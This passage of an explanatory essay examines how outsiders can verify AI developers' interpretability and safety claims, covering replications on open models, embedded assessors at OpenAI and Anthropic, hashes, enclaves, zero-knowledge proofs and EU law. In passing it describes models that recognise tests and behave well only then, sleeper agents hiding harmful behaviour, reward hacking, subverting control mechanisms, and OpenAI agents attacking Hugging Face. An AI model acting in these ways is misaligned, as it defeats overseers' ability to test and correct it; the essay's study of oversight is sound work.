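| Show that a system can do something at least once | Yes | Yes |
| Generate solutions that others can verify | Yes | Yes |
| Measure a model's performance | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only in principle | Yes |
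| Explain behaviour from internal mechanisms | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means the provider would first have to fix one or more of the three problems. The last row has no such condition because Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that gives users its internal states. Open weights are only sometimes enough, since explaining why a mechanism developed may also require the training data or versions of the model saved during training.

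Anthropic has Claude's internal states and can keep a fixed copy of the version it studies. The "No" in the last row therefore means that readers can't repeat its research, not that the research is unsound. Two of the three problems can affect readers even if they trust every number. A finding in a system card applies to the version that the developer examined, which may differ from the one a customer uses a few months later. A finding about the language model may not describe a product that adds prompts and filters to it. A developer can address both problems by naming the version and components it tested, which reveals nothing about the weights.

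Michaelov and colleagues want providers to guarantee that users can select an exact version and that old versions stay available for a reasonable period. They suggest hosting language models without the surrounding software. They also want providers to return the probability of any word a researcher chooses, which could reopen the leak that OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs to prevent, while stable versions carry no comparable risk.

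They advise researchers to use an open-weight model wherever possible, and otherwise to explain why they didn't. A sample checklist covers whether a paper makes general claims about a model, whether the model is stable and available for outsiders to validate, and whether the paper gives enough information to support its claims. Reviewers may reject a paper that fails to justify its use of a closed model. A more lenient conference checklist, reproduced in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), accepts limited access to a closed model as long as other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes rules specifically for safety claims. These checklists and proposals don't bind a company that publishes on its own website.

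### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work as evidence of safety when it isn't. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word more narrowly in *Safetywashing*, for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They scored dozens of models on general capability using standard tests, then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. MT-Bench measures how well a model's answers match human preferences, and researchers often treat it as a test of alignment. Its correlation with capability was 78.7%, while the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score just by training a bigger model and advertise the result as a safety improvement.

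A method for checking benchmark scores can't show whether a company oversells its interpretability findings. The best-known accusation of such overselling is *EIS XIII*, which Stephen Casper posted on the forum LessWrong as scasper (2024) the day Anthropic released its sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. Two weeks earlier, he had published ten predictions about what the company's next paper would achieve, and he judged that it had met only the first three. He called the experiments brilliant but said that they consisted of illustrative examples and selected proofs of concept, and did not show that the method beat existing ways of finding and fixing problems in a model. He also objected to general statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and said that Anthropic did not take part in peer review, which would normally restrain such claims.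 He wrote that he was beginning to worry that safety-washing might explain the company's approach better than practical safety work did.

One of Casper's examples did not hold up well. He suggested that Anthropic's publicity had contributed to a policy memo that declared the "black box" problem solved. Cody Rushing blamed a16z, the venture capital firm behind the memo. He pointed out that the Sonnet paper says it is unclear whether its measurements capture what matters, and that Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agreed with Rushing and accused a16z of lying to governments. Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair", but still thought that sweeping claims by researchers had helped the misconception spread.

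Nobody from Anthropic's team replied in the thread, though silence on a forum post usually isn't a sign of guilt. Chris Leong defended the research, arguing that learning whether the method worked on large models was important in itself and that independent researchers couldn't have run that experiment. Ryan Greenblatt thought the work was useful but overrated, which he found troubling in a field meant to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

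Casper's complaint about practical use is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Anthropic has built probes into the safeguards for its products. His complaint about comparisons still partly holds. Barez and colleagues report that automated auditing systems given a tool for asking questions about a model's activations did no clearly better than systems that studied only its behaviour.

Readers can judge whether evidence supports a claim much more easily than whether someone meant to mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) compares the strength of claims in interpretability papers with the strength of the methods behind them, and says this comparison measures ambiguity, not intent. When researchers write "the circuit", they may mean only the one they found, while a reader outside the field may think that no other exists. Even the gap between claims and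 methods was hard to judge. When seven language models repeated the ratings, their agreement on the size of the gaps was only 0.56, where 1 is perfect.

Published evidence makes such disputes more productive. Aaron Scher, another commenter, used Anthropic's public browser to examine a feature for the danger of uncontrollable AI. Some texts that were clearly about that danger barely activated the feature, so he doubted that it could serve as an alarm. He admitted to picking his example, but anyone could open the same page and look for others. If Anthropic had kept the browser private, Scher could not have examined the feature, and the company would have had no public record to cite against an accusation of hype.

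### Do open models provide the check?

Developers can reply that outsiders don't need the closed model, because they can try the same method on an open one. Several teams have tested findings about Claude this way.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activations while it runs, then asking the model whether it notices an injected thought. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injections about 20% of the time. That paper notes that results from proprietary models left it unclear whether anyone could reproduce the effect elsewhere. It reports the same core finding in an open Qwen model, with the code released.

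Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, went further by testing two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen noticed an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in up to 32%. Neither claimed to notice anything when the researchers had injected nothing. But Qwen named the concept correctly at most 14% of the time, and Llama at most 13%. Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in about three quarters. The researchers concluded that the models can tell that something is unusual without knowing what it is.

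They also asked Qwen questions to which the answer was plainly no. At one setting, the altered model said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often to the real question, so the researchers think the effect is genuine at some layers. At many other layers, it said yes just as often when they asked about a different model.

This valuable work gives people a new reason to ask what Claude is doing when it names an injected concept. Claude may recognise the concept, or it may only detect a disturbance, with the injection then making it more likely to talk about that concept. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders can run experiments on Qwen but not on Claude.

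In the second case, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations. The vectors were arranged along one axis from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and another from calm to excited (arousal), much as psychologists arrange human emotions. Anthropic has since used emotion vectors in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

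In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated Anthropic's analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Google's Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had published the list of emotions and the wording of its prompts, but not the stories, the emotionally neutral texts it used to correct the vectors, or the number of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell had to generate 205,200 new stories, again with Sonnet 4.5. The correlation between the pleasantness axis and human ratings was 0.72 for Gemma, compared with 0.81 for Claude. For arousal it was 0.67, almost identical to Claude's 0.66. Hollowell did not count the arousal result as a successful replication, because the match appeared only in late layers and only with all 171 emotions. Without Claude's activations, he could not check whether Anthropic's arousal result also depended on the choice of layers and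 emotions.

Anthropic has not released the stories it used, and they may affect the results. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) reports a similar experiment on two smaller open models, using stories written by each of them. The pleasantness axis appeared clearly, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. The arousal correlation reached 0.45 with one set of stories but stayed below 0.21 with the other. If arousal depends this much on which model wrote the stories, a difference between Claude and an open model could come from the stories, the models or both. Anthropic could let researchers rule out the stories as the cause by releasing them, and they contain none of Claude's weights or activations.

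Hollowell also left out the part of the original study that matters most for safety, the reported result that changing emotion vectors could induce misaligned behaviour. He studied a base model, which is poorly suited to that test because it has not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

These results support the methods. If a technique finds similar structures in models from several companies, the original team's software or choices are less likely to have produced them. The results also make the claims about Claude more plausible, since Claude belongs to the same broad family of systems. But they don't establish that a particular claim is true of Claude, and failed replications wouldn't refute it. If nobody could find the emotion axes in Gemma, Anthropic could plausibly explain the difference by saying that Claude is larger and trained differently.

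Checking an open model helps least when the claim is that a proprietary model lacks some property. If researchers search Qwen for signs of deception and find none, they learn almost nothing about whether Claude is deceptive, because the two models had different training. Finding such signs in Qwen wouldn't show that Claude has them either.

Open models are more useful for measuring how often a search fails. Researchers can train an open model to deceive, have analysts apply the developer's method without knowing which model they have, and count the misses. Barez and colleagues describe "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appears, and report that others could detect traces of this behaviour in the activations. Many such tests would give readers an estimate of how often an unsafe model appears safe, the figure on which the earlier calculation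 depends most. The estimate might be too optimistic for a closed model, though, since deliberately planted deception may be easier to find than deception that develops by accident.

*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports how Claude, ChatGPT and Grok describe their own processing, then looks for the mechanisms in two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen. It finds corresponding patterns but acknowledges that it can't verify that the same mechanisms operate in the commercial models. Verifying this would require access to the commercial models' activations, through either published weights or an API that returns them.

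## Can outsiders check a claim without its evidence being published?

A developer can let a few outsiders examine a closed model's internals under a confidentiality agreement. They study the evidence on the developer's machines and publish their conclusions but not the evidence. Company audits already work this way, since shareholders read the auditor's opinion but never see the invoices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company is trying this because it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of what it knows could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training.

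Long-established rules determine who may audit a company's accounts and what the auditor must report, but outside the few laws that call for AI audits, developers and their assessors negotiate these terms themselves. Readers therefore need to know the terms to judge how much to trust an assessor's conclusion.

### How deep an assessor has to look

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models* (January 2026) defines three levels of access for outside assessors who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon. The levels are based on how far assessors can get into the model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The last column below applies these levels to the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet.

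| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What an assessor could check about the bridge feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Only how the model writes about the bridge |
| AL2 | Grey-box: more than a customer gets, but not everything | Substantial | Which texts activate it, if the developer supplies the feature's scores |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Everything in the original paper, including what happens when someone forces the feature to a high value |

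How thoroughly an outside assessor can check an interpretability claim depends heavily on time. An assessor with white-box access and two days could rerun the developer's own tools, but training a new dictionary to see whether the same feature appears would take much longer.

In May 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argued for deeper white-box access, mainly to address evaluation awareness. If a model recognises a test and behaves well for that reason, more tests of the same kind will only produce more good behaviour. Its activations may show that it suspects a test even when its answers don't, as Anthropic reported for Claude on a coding benchmark.

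Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model just before release is not enough. One is evaluation awareness. Another is that a misaligned model might do serious damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The third is that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone would not show this.

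*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, extends the idea from models to companies. Auditors with deep and secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against standards. The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, from an examination of a system over a limited period (AAL-1) to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors (AAL-4).

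That scale is useful for interpretability claims because it shows what an assessor is assuming about the developer's honesty. An assessor who reruns a probe on activations that the company supplies can check the calculation, but needs more access to check that the activations came from the model on sale and that the company did not leave out unfavorable ones.

### From a claim to a published report

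Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around the developer's safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or falsify. In the earlier example, the developer claimed that a deception probe never scored above its threshold on 2,000 prompts and caught 70% of the copies trained to deceive. An assessment of that claim might go like this.

1. The company and the assessor write down the claim, including the version of the model, the layer and the threshold.
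2. They agree on what the assessor may see. For this claim, that would be the probe, the activations or a tool that computes the probe's scores, the 2,000 prompts, the deceptive copies, and the log of every other analysis the team ran.
3. The company approves the individual assessors and gives them laptops and desks, usually on its own premises so that nothing leaves the building.
4. The assessors rerun the probe, then try prompts of their own that the company has not seen.
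5. They interview the staff who did the work. An engineer might mention a probe that the team tried at another layer and dropped.
6. They draft a report, and the company reads it before publication and asks for redactions.
7. They publish what remains, with a note on what they could not see or could not say.

The company has some power over every step except perhaps the fourth. It can narrow the claim, refuse a document, reject an assessor, choose which engineers are available, or remove the paragraph about the dropped probe. It may do any of these things in good faith, for good security reasons. But readers who see only the final report can't tell a narrow assessment from a thorough one unless the assessors are allowed to describe the limits on their work.

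### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside assessors "employee-like access" in September 2026, after the company's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and the interpretability company Goodfire.

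Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI is the most fully described. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

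Apollo will get relevant code and datasets, training run results, and the models' written reasoning and rewards, and will be able to question unfinished versions of models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that this access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

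Those three grounds are similar to the ones developers give for omitting details from interpretability papers, and "technically infeasible" is the hardest for an outsider to dispute. Activations from every layer could fall under all three grounds, but a log of failed analyses would rarely fall under any of them.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. Apollo will write two reports, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

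Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule protects OpenAI from misremembered remarks, but it also weakens the best way to learn what safety reports tend to leave out, such as how many analyses a team abandoned. An assessor who hears about abandoned analyses would need to find the records or ask OpenAI to confirm them. Readers would still learn something from a refusal if Apollo could describe the subject.

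Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similarly detailed terms. Transluce expects to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in training without doing the intended task). Its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw chains of thought. They can request more access during the review. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

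Transluce has editorial control, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. This restriction may matter more than any redaction, because a company's newest and most capable models are often internal. Transluce will give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. The committee can act on a serious finding about an unreleased model, but the public would have to trust it to do so.

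METR's assessment concerns misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, METR sets its own priorities within the selected run and can question versions of the model saved during training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

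The access described for Apollo, METR and Transluce consists mostly of text, code and records. It would let them check many claims about what a model does in training and what it writes while reasoning. It is not clear that they could check a claim about a feature or a probe, because they would need activations or a tool that reads them.

### Goodfire's unusual position

Goodfire is the exception, because it will embed interpretability researchers who use its own software to analyse the models' internals. Of the four organisations, it looks best equipped to test a finding about activations. But its main task is to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the primary audience is its own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work progresses. OpenAI says assessors can publish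 their findings after the company redacts confidential information, according to an NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, but he welcomes it because OpenAI gets more help with interpretability. Both views seem right. A consultant who finds a fault and helps to fix it may do more for safety than an auditor who writes about it. But the public learns less, and a consultant who helped to design a safeguard is badly placed to judge it later.

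Goodfire may also have a financial conflict of interest. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more without the deal. If the report is accurate, the refusal is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire might hope for another offer, and publishing harsh findings about a possible buyer could make one less likely. This is a reason for readers to want to see Goodfire's contract terms, but it isn't evidence that its researchers will hold anything back.

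### What Anthropic allows

Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI has announced for any assessor. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and access much like an employee's.

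Six METR staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Read literally, the ban on architecture details would make interpretability findings harder to check, because the number of entries in a raw feature vector reveals the model's width. Anthropic could avoid this problem by giving METR a tool that returns a feature's scores without the vector, and by describing layers as fractions of the model's depth. METR could then test when a feature is active, though it would have to trust the tool.

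METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including some that are public only in redacted form. For its 2025 review of a pilot report, METR received existing internal material without redactions and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. It tried to indicate where this non-public evidence informed its conclusions. Doing so puts no burden on the developer and lets readers see which conclusions they could examine themselves and which they have to take on METR's word.

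SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards.

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded assessor would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work covers model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and whether models act as intended. At the time, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. By mid-October, Anthropic said its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

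Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic, with a multi-year agreement, announced in December 2025, to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients. That is hard to reconcile with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says assessors shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. The open letter's signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Accounting firms face the same problem when they sell consulting to companies they audit, and many countries restrict the practice.

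### Who controls the report?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that external assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some assessors had moved on.

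Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said it didn't accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said assessors who had worked with it before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published, while for new firms it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it didn't seek approval over the full text, that its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that assessors could disclose whether it had made major redactions. A contract seen by Reuters shows that some existing agreements bar assessors from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The tiers Anthropic announced a week later match its account fairly well and confirm that it can approve new firms' reports.

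Consider what a right of approval does to readers. Take the illustrative figures used earlier for a single analysis, which came back clean for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, and assume an assessor's verdict is equally reliable. A clean verdict still raises an even guess to 75%, because a veto over bad news doesn't change the good news. If the company blocks every unfavourable verdict, though, a report that never appears should lower the estimate sharply:

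P(safe | no report) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

Readers can draw that conclusion only if they know that someone carried out an assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic have both named assessors in advance, so readers could at least notice a missing report, although reports also run late for ordinary reasons. If a company could hire assessors quietly, veto the unfavourable reports and publish the rest, readers would again face the selective reporting that makes a clean result nearly worthless as evidence.

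The companies' worries about leaks are reasonable too. An assessor who spends months inside one developer and then moves to a rival still knows what they learned there, and redacting reports can't change that. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring assessors embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. OpenAI's published protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But few organisations have the skills for this work, and METR is assessing both companies. A strict ban on working for two developers at once would force METR to choose between them, and the public would lose an assessor who can compare them.

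The person who described past dealings to Reuters identified the hardest cases, in which information that a company considers crucial intellectual property is also relevant to a model's risks. In interpretability, a finding about how a training method affects deception would be such a case, but the number of prompts a team tried would not.

### What a redaction notice can tell readers

The METR and Redwood Research exercise inside OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, had the most restrictive publication terms. CNA reported in October that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the two nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary and let OpenAI redact sensitive information. They could not independently disclose that OpenAI had made redactions, though they could in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected greater transparency in future.

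By November, Apollo and Transluce had secured the right to explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. METR can go further at Anthropic by publicly disputing a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

How much such a notice helps depends on how specific it is. "Some information has been removed" could describe a layer number or the most important failure in the report. Compare these two possible notices about the imagined deception probe:

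- OpenAI removed the probe's layer. We know which layer it was, and the omission does not affect our conclusion.
- OpenAI removed the number of analyses its team ran. We have seen the number, and it makes us less confident than the published results would suggest.

A notice that a fact was withheld at a company's request reveals no secret but still provides readers with most of the information they lost. It also gives companies a mild incentive to withdraw weak requests, since the notice may look worse than the fact itself. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for assessors' working conditions, which would make notices from different assessors easier to compare.

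The signatories of the Forum's letter ask for more. They accept redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. The letter had more than 100 signatories when the Forum published it on 18 September, and more than 200 by October. Some of them work for METR and Transluce, which gain influence if companies accept the conditions, so the number of signatories isn't independent proof that the conditions are right. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter, and that these included time to fix findings before publication. This is easy to reconcile with the letter if the period is fixed, but an open-ended period would amount to a veto on publication.

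Notices can't record what assessors decide not to write. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents in a separate investigation. They told Reuters that they had changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings, but said that when drafting, editing and redacting they had taken into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting assessors after serious incidents. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that assessors know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

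### Is this "employee-like" access?

Several researchers say OpenAI's November arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could see the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. According to NPR's story on Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI must approve the employees Apollo speaks to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

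Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and the company later fired him and two other safety employees. He called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" and argued that embedded auditing can't achieve its aims if the auditors come in "to do a specific job". Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Neither source is neutral, since Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright and Korbak has his own grievance. Transluce is a better source, and it says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

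OpenAI replied to NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not already on the approved list, and have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 that did not specify how companies should conduct them.

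Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to, but he also thinks it fails to keep Altman's promise. That seems a fair reading of the published terms, at least for now. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and its terms will show whether assessors are getting deeper access.

Restrictions on talking to staff may do more harm than restrictions on documents when an assessor is checking a claim about a model's internals. Analyses that a team dropped often leave no report, only a message saying the result looked odd. An assessor who is allowed to search Slack or talk freely to the engineers has a fair chance of learning about those analyses.

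Even with full access, the volume of evidence can overwhelm a small team. METR and Redwood's investigators initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six across three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps, and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

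### Fixing the evidence in advance with a hash

Cryptography can reduce how much an assessor has to take on trust. The simplest tool is a hash function, such as the widely used SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

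A developer can use this to prove that it did not adjust a test after seeing the result. It writes a document, m, that states the probe, the threshold and the prompts, and publishes

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

where r is a long random number placed in front of the document. The developer then runs the test. Later it shows r and m to an assessor, who recomputes c and confirms that it matches. The random number stops outsiders from guessing. Without it, a rival who suspected what the document contained, except for the threshold, could hash every plausible threshold and look for a match.

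A developer can also publish a hash of a model's weights in its system card without revealing the weights. An on-site assessor can then check that the file under examination is the one the card describes.

Large records need a slight extension, called a Merkle tree, in which the developer hashes each record, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one remains, and publishes that one. With about a million records, it needs just 20 further hashes to prove that any particular record was in the set. An assessor with little time can then pick records at random and recompute them. If the developer had misreported 1% of the probe's scores, a check of 300 random prompts would find at least one false score with probability

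1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

All of this works today, for models of any size, at almost no cost. But a hash can't show whether the developer had already run the test privately and chosen a threshold that the model passes. To prevent this, the assessor can choose some of the prompts after the developer has committed to the probe and threshold. A developer could also publish hashes for five analyses and reveal only the clean one, although readers would see that four remained sealed. The same model can produce slightly different activations on different hardware, so the assessor should check that recomputed scores agree within a small tolerance and not expect their hashes to match.

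### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts a program's data so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The chip can also sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the exact program it is running. Suppose Anthropic loads Claude's weights into an enclave and METR loads prompts it wants to keep secret. A program that both have inspected computes the probe's scores and releases only a total. METR doesn't see the weights, and Anthropic can't train its next model to pass the prompts because it doesn't see them.

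Enclaves offer imperfect protection. In 2025, academic researchers presented an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD enclaves. The attack requires physical access to the server, which rules out remote hackers but not a developer that owns the building where its model is being assessed. A large model also runs across many chips, so the enclave has to cover all of them and the connections between them.

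Enclaves work best when the assessor knows in advance what to compute, such as the score of one probe on a fixed set of prompts. But much interpretability work is exploratory, and an assessor who notices a strange feature will want to look at related ones. Each new program would need both sides' approval, and each additional output would reveal a little more of the information the enclave protects.

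A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. It is a short file that lets a reader verify that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the private numbers used. The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which fixes them much as a hash would. It then proves that a model with those weights, running on a listed prompt, gave activations on which the probe scored below the threshold. Anyone could check the proof, so the public would not need an assessor for this part.

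The difficulty is the cost of producing it. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, reported proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. A proof for one run took under 15 minutes to make and occupied less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 2,000 prompts in the imagined probe test would take

2,000 × 15 minutes = 500 hours,

or about three weeks on one such machine. Developers rarely disclose the size of their leading models, but if one had 100 times as many weights and the cost grew in proportion, the same test would take more than five years of machine time. A company could spread the work over many machines or prove a random sample of the prompts. These systems also do their arithmetic with rounded whole numbers, so the proof applies to a slightly altered copy of the model, and the developer would have to show that the alteration doesn't change the probe's scores.

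A proof also cannot establish that the probe measures deception. It could confirm that the probe caught 70% of the copies trained to deceive, if the developer had committed to those copies too. To judge whether those copies resemble a model that became deceptive by accident, an assessor would need to know how the researchers trained them, which means reading the training data and talking to the people who chose it.

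## What do laws and official codes require, and what do they let developers redact?

Embedded assessors see what a developer agrees to show them, but legislators can make disclosure compulsory. Since 2024, the EU, California and New York have passed laws that cover the most advanced models. These laws mostly require developers to assess and report serious risks using methods they choose. A developer therefore doesn't have to look inside its model, but if it cites a finding about the model's internals as evidence that the model is safe, it may have to show someone the data behind that finding.

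In a hypothetical case, a developer's system card reports that a feature linked to deceiving the company's staff never rose above a set level on 2,000 test prompts, and gives this as one reason for releasing the model. The card omits the layer, the feature vector and the prompts. It also omits four other internal analyses, all of which raised alarms.

### What the EU's regulator can see

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Article 53*, the main rule, requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found. They must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also tell companies that build products on the model about its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary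 of the training content.

Trade secrets limit what a developer has to tell those business customers, but not what it has to tell the AI Office. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to keep whatever they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code, except where the Trade Secrets Directive lets people reveal a secret. A developer therefore can't withhold test results from them merely because the results are commercially valuable.

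A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 of the EU AI Act favours companies. It says regulators may disclose confidential material only where this is "strictly necessary", which the Act doesn't define, while a company can claim trade secrecy with little proof and often obstruct access with the claim alone. The post appeared a year before the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could not request information, model access or recalls until 2 August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

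In the invented case, secrecy seems to be a greater obstacle to onward disclosure than to the AI Office's access. Article 53 entitles the Office to the developer's test results even if they are secret, but the Office would find it hard to share them with the public or an independent researcher.

### What the EU Code of Practice adds

The EU published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that sets out in more detail how developers can comply. Following it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its obligations. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta refused.

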